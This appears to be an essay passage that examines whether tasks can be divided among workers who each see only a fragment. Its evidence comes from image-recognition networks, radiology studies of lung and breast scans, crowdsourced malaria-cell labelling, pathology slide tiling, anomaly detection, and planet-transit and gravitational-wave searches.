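The drop to 28% may not count against the BagNet account. Changing the order of patches shouldn't affect a network that only adds up their evidence, but cutting up the image also creates artificial edges. A 33-pixel patch placed at random on a grid of 37-pixel squares avoids every cut only about 2% of the time, so nearly all the patches a BagNet scores would contain a seam not found in real photographs. These seams could make the network fail badly. Brendel and Bethge had pointed out that it is hard to scramble a picture without changing its local features, which is why they used a method for generating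 textures.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that a larger drop in accuracy after shuffling than after blurring may only mean that shuffling destroyed more of the useful information. To measure this damage, they describe every picture with a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is 1 − J(changed) / J(original), so 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before.

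Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the picture, which leaves no seams. When blur and warping did equal damage, as measured by hand-designed features, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that different features, operations or pictures might change the result.

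Much of this dispute doesn't matter for splitting a picture among workers. A flamingo's feathers are texture and its beak is local shape, but each fits inside a small patch, and the evidence from both can be added up. It matters more whether a network uses the arrangement of the patches.

### The same tiles, a different animal

Doshi and colleagues tested this with pictures they call object anagrams. They used an image generator to produce 16 square tiles that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. They made 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal, and a network solves a pair only if it names both animals. Random guessing has a 1 in 81 chance of solving a pair. A rule that adds up separate votes on the tiles gives both pictures the same answer, so it can never solve a pair, however well it reads each tile. The animal is a relational pattern here, like whether the two squares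 match in the earlier example.

BagNet patches can straddle the joins between tiles, so in principle a BagNet could recognise the animals from the parts of the image around the joins. In practice the three versions solved 2, 1 and 4 pairs, while an ordinary ResNet-50 solved 12. The table compares the 33-pixel BagNet with some other networks and shows how often their first guess is right on ImageNet. The last three are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other.

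| Network | First guess right on ImageNet | Anagram pairs solved, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 4 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs | 76.4% | 17 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures paired with text | 75.0% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on pictures without labels | 84.1% | 44 |

The best of the 86 networks came close to the people Doshi and colleagues tested on the same pictures. To see how DINOv2 does this, the researchers restricted which patches could exchange information. Performance collapsed when each patch could use information only from patches one or two steps away, especially if the restriction was in the middle layers. It changed little when each patch could use information only from more distant patches. The network therefore has to exchange information between patches across the picture before it produces an answer, rather than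 relying on independent votes.

The accuracy that Brendel and Bethge measured still shows how much votes on small patches can achieve, but their account of how other networks work has held up less well. It fits VGG-16 closely and ResNet-50 partly, but not SigLIP or DINOv2. The results on shuffled photographs point the same way. On the 6-by-6 grid, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy, and CLIP, another network trained on pictures paired with text, kept 76%, almost the same share as people. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that vision transformers generally held up better than CNNs against blurring and warping.

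The evidence is limited because the anagrams are artificial pictures of nine animals in black paint on a grey background, and because none of these studies tested the large general-purpose models of 2026, which take both images and text.

The ViT trained on labelled photographs and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet's ordinary photographs, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. Naming everyday objects apparently requires little sense of how their parts are arranged, at least up to an accuracy of about 75%.

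Other kinds of picture may depend even less on how their patches are arranged. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on five collections of photographs taken from above the ground, for tasks such as telling farmland from housing. Shuffling the patches reduced accuracy less than it did for everyday photographs, while smoothing away the texture reduced it much more. A field looks much the same in every part, so workers who each saw one square of it should lose relatively little accuracy by voting.

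## Can a medical scan be read in pieces?

Unlike a photograph of a field, a chest X-ray is almost all background. A radiologist checking for a lung nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer, is looking for one place about a centimetre across. This search seems ideal for dividing up, because one worker would have the nodule in their fragment and the others would only have to report that they see nothing.

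### One spot on a film

Radiologists failed to report up to 30% of the small abnormalities on chest films, although they could see them once someone pointed them out. Eye-tracking showed that readers who believed they had searched a film properly had never looked directly at large parts of the lungs. In 1969 Llewellyn-Thomas suggested dividing the film so that readers would have to search all of it.

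In *Global and segmented search for lung nodules of different edge gradients*, Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1980) had staff and resident radiologists search some films whole and others in six sections, viewed one at a time. The radiologists did not find more nodules when searching in sections, but they reported more that were not there. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) gives the increase in false positives as 37%.

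A reader can cut false positives by demanding stronger evidence, but will then miss more real nodules. To compare readers fairly, researchers use an index of detectability, written d′, which is the difference between the average strength of the evidence in abnormal images and in normal ones, measured in standard deviations. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Someone with a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer is right 69% of the time if half the images are abnormal. By an index of this kind, the radiologists did worse with sections than with whole films, so asking them to be stricter would not have made them perform as well with sections.

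The researchers' explanation is that radiologists judge a doubtful spot by comparing it with the rest of the chest. The end of a rib or a blood vessel can look like a nodule, more so in some patients than in others. One radiologist, who looked back and forth between two sections before deciding about doubtful spots, had about the same false-positive rate with sections as with whole films. This is what we would expect if the explanation is right, but the evidence comes from only one reader.

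The 1981 experiments tested for these comparisons directly. The researchers added artificial nodules 1.3 cm wide to copies of two normal films. After a cross had directed their gaze to the spot, three experienced readers saw each film for between 60 and 480 milliseconds, too briefly to compare the spot with anything else. Their accuracy on nodules stopped improving after 180 milliseconds, at 84%. They always recognised the clearest nodules at the longest exposure, but got the faintest ones right only 53% of the time.

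Four other radiologists then searched ten of the films freely while a tracker followed their eyes. The researchers counted a comparison whenever a reader looked at a nodule, looked at least 5 degrees away and then looked back. Readers made comparisons for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 55% of those they reported with moderate confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence and 86% of those they looked at but did not report.

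These figures show that unsure readers look away and return, but not necessarily to compare. A reader might search elsewhere and then come back to a spot that still bothered them. Carmody and colleagues also contrast the 19% to 86% with a rate of only 1.7% on normal films, but the 1.7% is a share of eye movements, while the other figures are shares of nodules. Readers made 59 such movements in 94 viewings of normal films, or about 0.6 per viewing, so the movements were more common than the 1.7% suggests. The rise in false positives is better evidence for the explanation, because readers who lose their standard of comparison should mistake more ribs and vessels for nodules.

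Making readers look at every part of the film could not have helped much anyway, because in earlier eye-tracking work radiologists had looked at 70% of the nodules they missed and had failed to look at only the other 30%.

Separate workers would probably do worse than these radiologists, who each eventually saw all six sections and could remember what this patient's ribs looked like. The nodule fits inside one fragment, but the evidence is only partly additive because readers use the other five sections to judge how much weight a faint spot deserves.

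### A lung in 300 slices

Looking in the right place is a much bigger part of the problem in a computed tomography (CT) scan. A chest scan is a stack of about 300 cross-sections, each with more than 260,000 pixels. A radiologist who spends five minutes on the scan has one second per cross-section.

*Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening* (Rubin, 2015) describes an experiment in which 13 radiologists searched real scans for computer-generated nodules 5 millimetres wide. They found 49% of the nodules on average, with individual scores from 30% to 73%. Their gaze came within 50 pixels of only 27% of the lung. They recognised 65% of the nodules in that area and almost none of the quarter that lay outside it.

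If workers divided the lung so that somebody looked closely at every part, and each recognised nodules at the same rate of 65%, they would find 65% of all the nodules instead of 49%. They would also look closely at nearly four times as much tissue, and the 1980 result suggests that they would raise more false alarms. The readers had also chosen well where to look, since the 27% of the lung they looked at closely contained three quarters of the nodules. Perhaps they noticed something at the edge of their vision and moved towards it, or knew where nodules tend to be easy to miss, but a worker given a fixed block of lung could not choose where to look in either of these ways.

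How the scan is cut also matters. A blood vessel that runs straight through a slice appears on it as a round dot, like a nodule, and only the neighbouring slices show that it continues. The difference between nodule and vessel is therefore a relational pattern for a worker with a single slice, but a worker with a block 20 slices deep could see the difference directly. Rubin reports a study of 56 lung cancers that were visible on an earlier scan but that the reader missed, 38% of which were about the same size as the vessels around them.

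Radiologists search lung scans in two ways. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one part of the lung and scroll quickly through the stack, while "scanners" search one slice fully before moving on. Drillers found 60% of nodules and scanners 48%. The readers chose their own style, so the better readers may have preferred drilling, but the difference suggests that workers would do better with blocks of the scan than with slices.

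Better coverage would mostly find more small nodules, many of them harmless. In two large screening trials, radiologists caught 94% to 96% of the lung cancers in repeat rounds, although the overall figure in one trial was 85% after counting cancers that turned up between scans.

### Signs spread through the tissue

Radiologists sometimes say that an image looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it, which is the radiological version of gist. In 1975 Kundel and Nodine showed readers chest films too briefly for any search, and the readers still detected lesions better than chance.

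Readers find fewer lung cancers in a glimpse than with unlimited time. *Lung lesions* (Oestmann and colleagues, 1988) compared detection rates at a setting where readers wrongly flagged 20% of the films. In a quarter of a second, they caught 70% of obvious cancers and 30% of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they caught 98% and 74%. Flagging 20% of films at random would catch 20% of cancers, so a glimpse helped very little with subtle ones.

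Karla Evans and her colleagues have studied gist in mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. According to *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists in their first experiments reached a d′ of about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and about 1 after two seconds. When asked to mark the abnormality on a blank outline of the breast, the radiologists did no better than chance. People without training could not do either task.

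If the radiologists knew that something was wrong but not where, the signal might not come from the lesion. *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) tested this on specialists who read thousands of mammograms a year. They saw each image for half a second, then rated how normal it looked. The last column of the table converts d′ into accuracy for an unbiased reader when half the images are abnormal.

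| What the radiologist saw | d′ against normal images | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both breasts, one with a lesion | 1.14 | 72% |
| One breast, with a lesion | 1.16 | 72% |
| The healthy breast of a woman with a lesion in the other | 0.59 | 62% |
| Patch containing the lesion | 1.47 | 77% |
| Patch without the lesion, from the same breast | 0.33 | 57% |
| Patch without the lesion, from the other breast | 0.40 | 58% |

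Eleven radiologists could tell, slightly better than chance, whether a patch of a breast scan with no lesion in it came from a woman with cancer. Each patch was 256 pixels square and showed about an eighth of a breast. The radiologists did as well with patches from the healthy breast as with patches from the affected one. Fragments with no lesion therefore carry some signal of disease, which is close to the best case for splitting an image among workers.

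The radiologists do not seem to have been judging abnormality by breast density, even though dense breasts carry a higher risk of cancer. When two other radiologists rated the density of the images, their ratings had almost no connection with the impressions of abnormality, and their ratings of the patches did not help tell normal from abnormal. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a larger experiment might find a link.

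The signal is in the fine detail. d′ was 0.97 for mammograms reduced to their fine texture, almost the same as for intact images, but only 0.26 for those reduced to their coarse structure. Ordinary scenes are different, since people can recognize a kitchen even when it is blurred. An overseer who gets a tiny, blurred copy of a mammogram would lose most of the signal, while one who gets a sharp patch would keep some of it.

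### Adding up eight patches

If the evidence in the patches were independent, the combined d′ would grow with the square root of the number of patches. Eight patches, each with a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40, would give a combined d′ between 0.9 and 1.1. Evans and colleagues make this calculation and note that the result is close to the scores for whole breasts. They add that the patches may not be entirely independent, because some of the whole-breast scores are lower than predicted.

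The whole breasts in that comparison contained lesions, and the patches did not. The fairer comparison is with the healthy breast, which also had no lesion. Eight patches at 0.40 should give 1.13 there, but the radiologists scored only 0.59, which is what about two independent patches would give. If every pair of patches shares the same correlation ρ, then n patches together give

d′ₙ = d′₁ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

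With d′₁ = 0.40 and eight patches, a total of 0.59 requires ρ to be about 0.38. At that value, even an unlimited number of workers looking at patches of the same breast would reach only about 0.65. This estimate is rough because different radiologists judged the breasts and the patches. Half a second may also have been too short for a radiologist to take in a whole breast. If so, eight workers with a patch each could beat one radiologist.

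A later replication makes the second possibility look less likely. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* compared radiologists' performance with half a second and with unlimited time, on mammograms that included healthy opposite breasts and images from before the cancer developed. The gist signal was present in both conditions, and it was not much stronger with unlimited time.

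Other replications have found the signal in earlier mammograms. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms of women who later developed cancer, and found the signal in images with no visible signs of the disease. Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019), in *Detecting the "gist" of breast cancer in mammograms*, report the signal three years before localised signs appeared.

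The weakness is that readers often disagree. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms twice after half-second views. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, only 13 reached the minimum standard of 0.6 for agreeing with themselves, and none reached 0.75, which indicates good reliability. Agreement between radiologists was 0.31.

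Low agreement between readers is less of a problem when a scheme combines many workers, because much of the disagreement is noise that averages out. If one reader's reliability is 0.31, the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to calculate the reliability of an average, gives about 0.82 for the mean of ten. The mean would be stable, but it would still contain any mistakes the readers share.

Gist is also far too weak to diagnose cancer. About 0.3% of women screened for breast cancer have it. Among 10,000 women, an unbiased reader with a d′ of 1 would flag 21 of the 30 with cancer and about 3,100 of the women without it. Gist may still be useful as an extra clue. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* describes 19 radiologists who rated 60 cases once after a flash of the image and once in the normal way, and concludes that the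 flash ratings contain evidence that detailed inspection misses.

Nobody can say exactly what the radiologists are responding to, so this looks like the sort of knowledge Wei Dai expected would be lost when a task is broken up. But workers can acquire it without an explanation. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 untrained people nine training sessions, telling them only the correct category of each image. Afterwards, 12 of the 15 did better on every type of mammogram. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that software can also imitate the impression, using measurements computed over the whole image.

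Medicine has an advantage over Wei Dai's example of the two similar faces, because a biopsy, or a cancer that appears two years later, labels a mammogram without anyone having to recognise the disease in the image. Those labels can be used to train people or programs to read patches of a mammogram, and a mistake that every radiologist makes would not affect the labels.

### Two breasts and two views

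Asymmetry between the breasts is a warning sign, but a worker who sees the scan of only one breast cannot detect it, just as a worker who sees only one of the two squares cannot tell whether they match.

In the half-second experiments, radiologists showed little sign of using symmetry. They did as well with one breast (d′ = 1.16) as with both (1.14). When Evans and colleagues replaced the healthy breast with one from another woman, d′ fell to 0.66. They conclude that symmetry may be part of the signal but is not necessary. Since seeing the second breast did not help, it seems at least as likely that the mismatched pairs confused the radiologists, because two normal breasts from different women also look different.

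Radiologists normally compare the two breasts, and some research suggests that a difference in density between them is a stronger sign of near-term cancer risk than age or average density. This comparison is easy to split among workers once somebody knows to ask for density. Each worker reports the density of one breast as a number, and whoever combines the reports subtracts one from the other. A distortion in the tissue of one breast has no such number, so the worker who sees the other breast would have to describe its normal tissue in enough detail for somebody to notice what is missing.

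A similar problem arises within one breast. Radiographers normally take two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review from January 2026, reports that between 9% and 38% of breast cancers can appear in only one of the two views. Readers often dismiss such a finding as normal tissue or harmless asymmetry. If separate workers each had one view, a rule that required both to find something suspicious would miss those cancers, while a rule that required only one would also flag the many harmless shadows that appear in a single view.

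The review describes a 41-year-old woman whose cancer showed as a subtle distortion in one view. The first reader did not report it, but a second reader, working independently, did, and the hospital recalled her. Both readers had the complete set of images, so this case is an argument for using several readers, but not for showing each of them fewer images.

### Cells that can be counted

Malaria parasites live inside red blood cells, so a blood smear can be split into single cells, each judged infected or healthy without looking at its neighbours. The task is then to count the infected cells. A pathologist normally checks at least 1,000 cells before declaring a sample free of malaria.

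*Distributed Medical Image Analysis and Diagnosis through Crowd-Sourced Games* (Mavandadi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2012) turned the reading of cell images into a computer game. Players saw frames of cell images, each 50 pixels square, and used a syringe to "kill" the infected cells. Then they pressed a button to collect the rest as healthy. They had no medical background, but they did have some training. Before they could play, they had to label 261 cells with more than 99% accuracy, which allows at most two mistakes.

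The researchers mixed cells with known labels in with the others to measure each player's reliability. They then chose the most probable label for each cell given everyone's answers, which is the kind of weighted vote recommended in the theory of independent judgments.

They also wrote a program to do the same job. In a third arrangement, the program labelled everything, then 27 players relabelled the 459 cells whose labels were least certain.

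| Who labelled the 5,055 cells | Accuracy | Infected cells found | Infected cells missed, out of 471 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 players | 99.0% | 95.1% | 23 |
| Program | 96.3% | 69.6% | 143 |
| Program, with players on the doubtful cells | 98.5% | 89.4% | 50 |

Calling every cell healthy would have scored 90.7%, so the accuracy figures make every method look better than it was. The researchers describe the mixed arrangement as comparable to having people label everything, with a tenth of the human work, but it missed twice as many infected cells. The program had confidently called some of those cells healthy, and no player ever saw them.

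In a larger test with 7,045 cells, 20 players reached 98.8% accuracy and found 97.8% of the infected cells. The game took each player under an hour on average. Adding players mainly increased the share of infected cells found. Even when the researchers combined only the worst players, 15 of them found more than 95% of the infected cells.

An infectious disease expert labelled each cell in the microscope's field of view before the researchers cropped it, and those labels served as the right answers. So the players matched one expert to within 1.25%, on cells from laboratory cultures and a set of training images. Mavandadi and colleagues stress that the players did not diagnose anybody. They expect diagnosing patients to be easier, because errors on single cells matter less when a smear has thousands of cells.

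That depends on how many cells are infected. In the larger test, the players mistook about 1 in 105 healthy cells for infected ones. In a sample of 1,000 healthy cells, they would report nine or ten as infected. If 5% of a patient's cells are infected, they would report about 58, clearly more than a healthy sample would produce. If only one cell in 1,000 is infected, they would report between ten and eleven, and the patient would look healthy.

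Adding more players would not fix this. The false alarm rate hardly fell as the researchers added players, which suggests that people were misreading the same cells, perhaps because of a speck of stain. At low infection rates, the scheme would need a different final step, such as having an expert examine the ten cells that the players flagged. The expert would still not have to examine the other 990.

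### Candidates that software has picked

A polyp is a growth in the colon that can turn into cancer. Radiologists can look for polyps by moving through a three-dimensional model of the colon made from a CT scan. This is tedious because most of the colon has no polyps. Software can mark suspicious places, but most of the places it marks are not polyps.

Ronald Summers and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health wanted to know how people judge these marks. According to the NIH, radiologists often ignore correct marks and are too busy to take part in long experiments, so Summers recruited laypeople over the internet.

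*Distributed Human Intelligence for Colonic Polyp Classification in Computer-aided Detection* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2012) found no significant difference between crowd workers and the detection software at telling real polyps from false marks. The workers had minimal training, and the result covers polyps of 6 millimetres or larger, according to AuntMinnie's *Mob rule*. *Strategies for Improved Interpretation of Computer-Aided Detections for CT Colonography* (McKenna, Wang and colleagues, 2012) then tried different ways of using such a crowd to interpret the marks.

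In this comparison, the software searched the whole colon and chose every candidate, and the workers only checked its suggestions. The workers never saw polyps that the software missed. Programs of that period tended to miss flat polyps, polyps on or beside the natural folds of the colon, and polyps with contrast liquid stuck to them. If the software marks 90% of polyps and the crowd accepts 90% of those, the two together find 81%.

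In the mammogram experiment, radiologists scored higher on lesion patches (1.47) than on whole breasts, but the researchers already knew where the lesion was and had centred the patch on it.

### Slides cut into tiles

Pathologists diagnose many cancers by examining thin slices of tissue on glass slides. A scanned slide is too large to feed whole to an ordinary neural network, so engineers cut it into thousands of tiles. Marking which tiles contain cancer is slow and expensive, but hospitals already have a diagnosis for every slide.

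In 2019 Gabriele Campanella and colleagues showed how to train a network on the diagnoses alone, without marking where the tumour is, using slides of prostate tissue, skin and lymph nodes. A slide with cancer must have at least one tile with cancer in it, and a slide without cancer has none. The network scores every tile, and the highest score stands for the slide. Training pushes that score up if the slide has cancer and down if it doesn't.

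Adding up the scores suits gist, where every patch contributes a little, while taking the highest score suits a tumour that fills three tiles out of 10,000, because the 9,997 normal tiles cannot lower that score. However, a single mistake is then enough to misclassify a healthy slide. If the network mistakes one normal tile in 10,000 for cancer, 63% of healthy slides of that size will contain at least one such tile. To keep false alarms to 5% of healthy slides, the network can be wrong on only about five tiles in a million. Training works towards this automatically, because it corrects the most misleading tile on each healthy slide. Campanella and colleagues also trained a second network to read the most suspicious tiles together before deciding.

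Some mammogram networks take a similar approach, but one part of the network processes the whole image first. In a design by Yiqiu Shen and colleagues, that part picks a few suspicious regions, a second part examines them in full detail, and a third combines the results of both. The second part receives only fragments, but the first part uses the whole image to choose them.

Pathologists also need information that no single tile contains. When breast cancer has spread to a lymph node, they classify the deposit by its widest diameter: up to 0.2 millimetres, up to 2 millimetres, or more. A typical tile is about a tenth of a millimetre wide, so a 2-millimetre deposit stretches across nearly 20 of them. Counting the cancerous tiles is not enough, because 20 of them could lie in a row as one large deposit or be scattered over the node as many tiny ones. Telling these cases apart is like deciding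 whether a figure is in one piece, and it requires the same kind of report on what crosses each tile's border.

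## Can anomalies in a large dataset be found by workers who each see a share of it?

Records in a dataset have no fixed neighbours, unlike the tiles of a scanned slide, where a worker can report what crosses the border into the next tile. Whoever divides the records into shares decides which ones a worker sees together. A bank clerk, for example, could be given one customer's transactions or a random selection.

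How much the sorting matters depends on the type of anomaly. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, describe three types. A point anomaly is a single record that stands out from the rest, such as a payment far above the normal range. A contextual anomaly is a record that is odd only in its context. If a customer usually spends $100 a week but $1,000 in Christmas week, spending $1,000 in a July week is a contextual anomaly. A collective anomaly is a group of records that are odd only together. Their example is a computer log in which a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer together make up a typical attack, although each event also occurs harmlessly elsewhere in the log.

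A worker with a random share of the records can usually find a point anomaly, because a few thousand payments are enough to show what a normal one looks like. To find a contextual anomaly, the worker also needs the record's context, such as the month and the customer's usual weekly spending. If somebody adds this context to each record in advance, a worker who sees only that record can judge it. But that person has to know which context matters, and Chandola and colleagues note that this is not always easy to define.

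Random splitting hurts the detection of collective anomalies most. With 100 workers, the chance that three particular log entries from an attack all land in the same share is 1 in 10,000. Splitting the log by computer gives all three to one worker, unless the attacker spreads the steps over several computers. Card companies have grouped payments both by card owner and by place. A thief's shopping spree stands out in the owner's history, but one small withdrawal from each of 200 copied cards would stand out only in the cash machine's records. According to Chandola and colleagues, the interesting anomalies in most applications are contextual or collective, but most research on detection methods has dealt with point anomalies.

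### A faint signal in every share

An anomaly can also be spread so thinly that every share looks normal. Suppose 100 workers each hold one share and calculate a score for how far it departs from normal. Without an anomaly, the scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The anomaly raises each score by 0.5 on average. No worker would notice, because 31% of shares score at least 0.5 even without an anomaly.

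If the workers report their scores, someone can add them and divide the sum by √100. Without a signal, the result still averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but with the signal it averages 5, which is a clear detection. If the workers instead report only scores above 3, at least one worker reports in about 46% of cases with the signal and about 13% of cases without it.

The table compares four rules. The last column covers a different signal, which raises one worker's score by 5 and leaves the other 99 unchanged.

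| Rule for reporting an anomaly | No signal | Signal of 0.5 in every share | Signal of 5 in one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores, divided by 10, is above 3 | 0.1% | 98% | 0.6% |
| Any worker's score is above 3 | 13% | 46% | 98% |
| Any worker's score is above 4.2 | 0.1% | 1% | 79% |
| At least 65 of 100 workers have a score above 0 | 0.2% | 84% | 0.2% |

Raising the alarm threshold to 4.2 makes false alarms as rare as they are with the sum, but then the alarms almost never catch the spread-out signal. The last rule also uses a single bit from each worker, yet it detects that signal 84% of the time. It works because one worker's report of "above 0" is nearly worthless alone but useful when counted with the others, as in the work on sensors that send one bit each. The one-share signal gets lost in the sum, like a tumour that fills three tiles of a slide. Someone who receives all 100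 scores can apply both the sum and the alarm rule.

The 98% in the first row assumes that the workers' errors are independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of just 0.05, perhaps because all the records passed through the same faulty scanner, the combined score averages about 2 standard deviations instead of 5. The workers also have to know what to measure and measure it in the same direction, so that the small shifts add up instead of cancelling out.

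### Folding a star's light

When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks a little of the star's light. This passage is called a transit, and it repeats once every orbit. Astronomers searching for planets around other stars know how a transit changes the light, but not when one will occur. According to *A box-fitting algorithm in the search for periodic transits* (Kovács, Zucker and Mazeh, 2002), a transit typically takes up less than 5% of the orbit, and even a planet the size of Jupiter typically dims the star by less than 2%.

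Astronomers find transits too faint to see individually by folding the record. They choose a trial period, say five days, cut the record into five-day strips and lay the strips on top of each other. If the planet orbits in five days, all its transits line up at the same place, and averaging the strips reduces the noise. If the period is wrong, the transits mostly land in different places and the dip disappears. Kovács and colleagues usually tried 4,000 periods for each simulated star and looked for the one whose folded record best fitted a flat line with a single box-shaped dip.

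Their measure of how visible the dip will be is

α = (δ/σ) × √(nq)

where δ is the depth of the dip, σ is the noise in one reading, n is the number of readings and q is the fraction of the orbit spent in transit. The product nq is therefore the number of readings taken during transits. Kovács and colleagues expect a significant detection when α is above 6. If the dip is half as deep as the noise, that takes 144 readings in transit, or 7,200 readings in all if transits take up 2% of the orbit. As with the 100 scores, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of pieces.

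A worker who sees one strip learns almost nothing, because noise often produces faint dips. The Kepler space telescope watched more than 150,000 stars almost continuously for four years, taking a reading about every half hour. Its software first scored how much each moment in a star's record looked like a transit. *KEPLER's First Rocky Planet* (2011) describes how the software then folded these scores at many trial periods and combined the ones that lined up. The combined score had to reach 7.1 standard deviations. With four transits, each needs to score only about 3.6, and noise alone would produce very roughly 14 dips of that size per star, or two million across all the stars.

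Separate workers could score stretches of the record, but they would have to report a score for every moment, including the unremarkable ones. If each worker reported only convincing dips, the scores needed for folding would be missing. Regular spacing is a relation between dips, so only someone with the scores from several stretches can test for it. If the period is known, the scores can simply be added. Finding the period takes much more computation, and Robnik, Seljak and colleagues (2026), in *Exoplanet transit search at the detection limit*, identify folding over a dense grid of periods as the most computationally demanding part of the Kepler software.

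Deeper dips don't need any of this. *The Multiband Imaging Survey for High-Alpha PlanetS (MISHAPS) I* (2024) describes a search for hot Jupiters, giant planets very close to their stars, that examines each night's record by itself. The search found about 47% of the artificial transits added to the data and rejected about 99% of the nights without one.

### What a good total can hide

A high combined score can come from something other than a planet. *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in the First Twelve Quarters of Kepler* (2012) gives the example of four dips in a star's brightness, each 250 parts per million deep, which together score 10 standard deviations. Four dips of 20, 30, 50 and 900 parts per million get the same score because their depths have the same sum. But one planet should block about the same amount of light every time, so the unequal dips probably have another cause.

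Robnik and colleagues found a worse case among Kepler's candidates, KOI 7894.01. Its folded record looks like a planet's, and an earlier vetting program gave it a score of 84%. But when its five supposed transits are viewed one at a time, the second and fourth are sudden jumps in brightness, one upward and one downward. When averaged, the two jumps look like a dip.

An existing test rejects a candidate if fewer than three of its transits look genuine. KOI 7894.01 passes because three of its transits do. Robnik and colleagues instead remove the suspicious transits and check how much the combined score falls. For this candidate, the two jumps supplied most of the score, so the method flags it as a likely false alarm. It also flags several candidates previously thought to be Earth-like planets at a distance from their star where life might be possible, which could affect estimates of how common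 such planets are.

The remedy works with separate workers if they keep their fragments. Someone adds up the scores, finds a promising period, and then asks the workers whose fragments cover those dips what the dips look like. Answering takes little work because the question concerns only a handful of dips, and a worker can recognise a sudden jump without seeing the other transits.

### Gravitational waves without the phase

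A spinning neutron star, the dense remnant of an exploded star, should give off a faint, almost steady gravitational wave if it is not perfectly symmetrical. Finding such a wave with the two LIGO detectors in the United States would require combining months of data. *Einstein@Home all-sky "bucket" search for continuous gravitational waves* (McGloughlin, Martins and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of the whole sky that found none.

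The most sensitive method is a coherent search, which compares the whole record with templates. Each template is a predicted wave for one position in the sky, one frequency and one rate of frequency change, and its peaks and troughs must match the data from the first day to the last. The number of templates grows steeply with the length of the record, however, and most searches of this kind would need too much computation to be feasible. *Search for continuous gravitational waves from neutron stars in five globular clusters* (2026) still describes a coherent search of a full observing run as computationally intractable.

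Researchers therefore cut the record into segments, match the template to each one separately and add up the scores. Each score measures how strongly the wave appears in that segment, but not the wave's phase, the point it has reached in its cycle at a given time. The total therefore does not show whether the wave continues smoothly from one segment to the next.

Dreissigacker, Prix and Wette (2018), in *Fast and Accurate Sensitivity Estimation for Continuous-Gravitational-Wave Searches*, give the statistics needed to calculate how much sensitivity is lost by splitting a record into segments. The score for a stretch of pure noise averages 4, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. A signal raises the average by an amount that depends on its strength and the length of the stretch. Suppose it adds 100 over the entire record. The average score in a coherent search is then 104, compared with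 4 for noise. If the record is split into 100 segments that each contain a hundredth of the signal, each segment averages 5 instead of 4, and the total averages 500 instead of 400. The standard deviation of the noise in that total is about 28, so the signal stands out by only 3.5 standard deviations. With 1,000 segments, it stands out by 1.1.

Dreissigacker and colleagues also quote the older formulas for the weakest wave that each method can detect nine times out of ten:

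whole record: h = 11.4 × √(S/T)

N segments: h = κ × N^(1/4) × √(S/T), with κ between 7 and 9

Here h is the amplitude of the wave, S is the noise level and T is the total amount of data. If researchers collect 16 times as many segments of the same length, a coherent search can detect a wave 4 times fainter, but adding up segment scores can detect one only 2 times fainter. If the total amount of data is fixed, cutting it into 16 times as many segments doubles the weakest detectable amplitude.

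The fourth root appears because a segment's score depends on the square of the amplitude. A wave half as strong shifts each score a quarter as much, so 16 times as many scores are needed to make up for it. In the 100-share example, the scores were proportional to the signal, so four times as many were enough to make up for halving it.

*Searches for Continuous-Wave Gravitational Radiation* (2022) calls the fourth-root rule universal for large numbers of segments. Dreissigacker and colleagues say it needs 100 to 1,000 segments or more. The formulas show that the rule fails below that, because with a single segment the two searches are identical, yet the second formula gives a smaller amplitude than the first.

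Losing the phase is still often worthwhile, because a computer that has only enough power for a coherent search of a few days may find fainter waves by combining scores from months of short segments. Some searches add the scores, and others count the segments whose score passes a threshold, much like counting the workers with a score above 0.

### Sharing out the templates

Einstein@Home, a project in which volunteers lend their idle computers, did 45% of the first stage of the search by McGloughlin and colleagues, and research computers did the rest. The researchers cut six months of data into 18 segments of 244 hours. They divided 2.2 × 10¹⁹ templates into 10 million work units, each covering about 225 points in the sky and a frequency band 1 hertz wide. One unit took about 40 minutes on a particular graphics card, so a single card of that type would have needed about 760 years to do them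 all.

These units divide the templates among the computers but not the six months of data. Each volunteer's computer checks a few sky positions against all 18 segments of the data, which is possible because testing one position does not depend on the result for another. Each unit returns only its 6,250 best results for every twentieth of a hertz, so a real but faint signal can be lost if noise produces stronger results. In a test with simulated signals, 89% survived the first stage.

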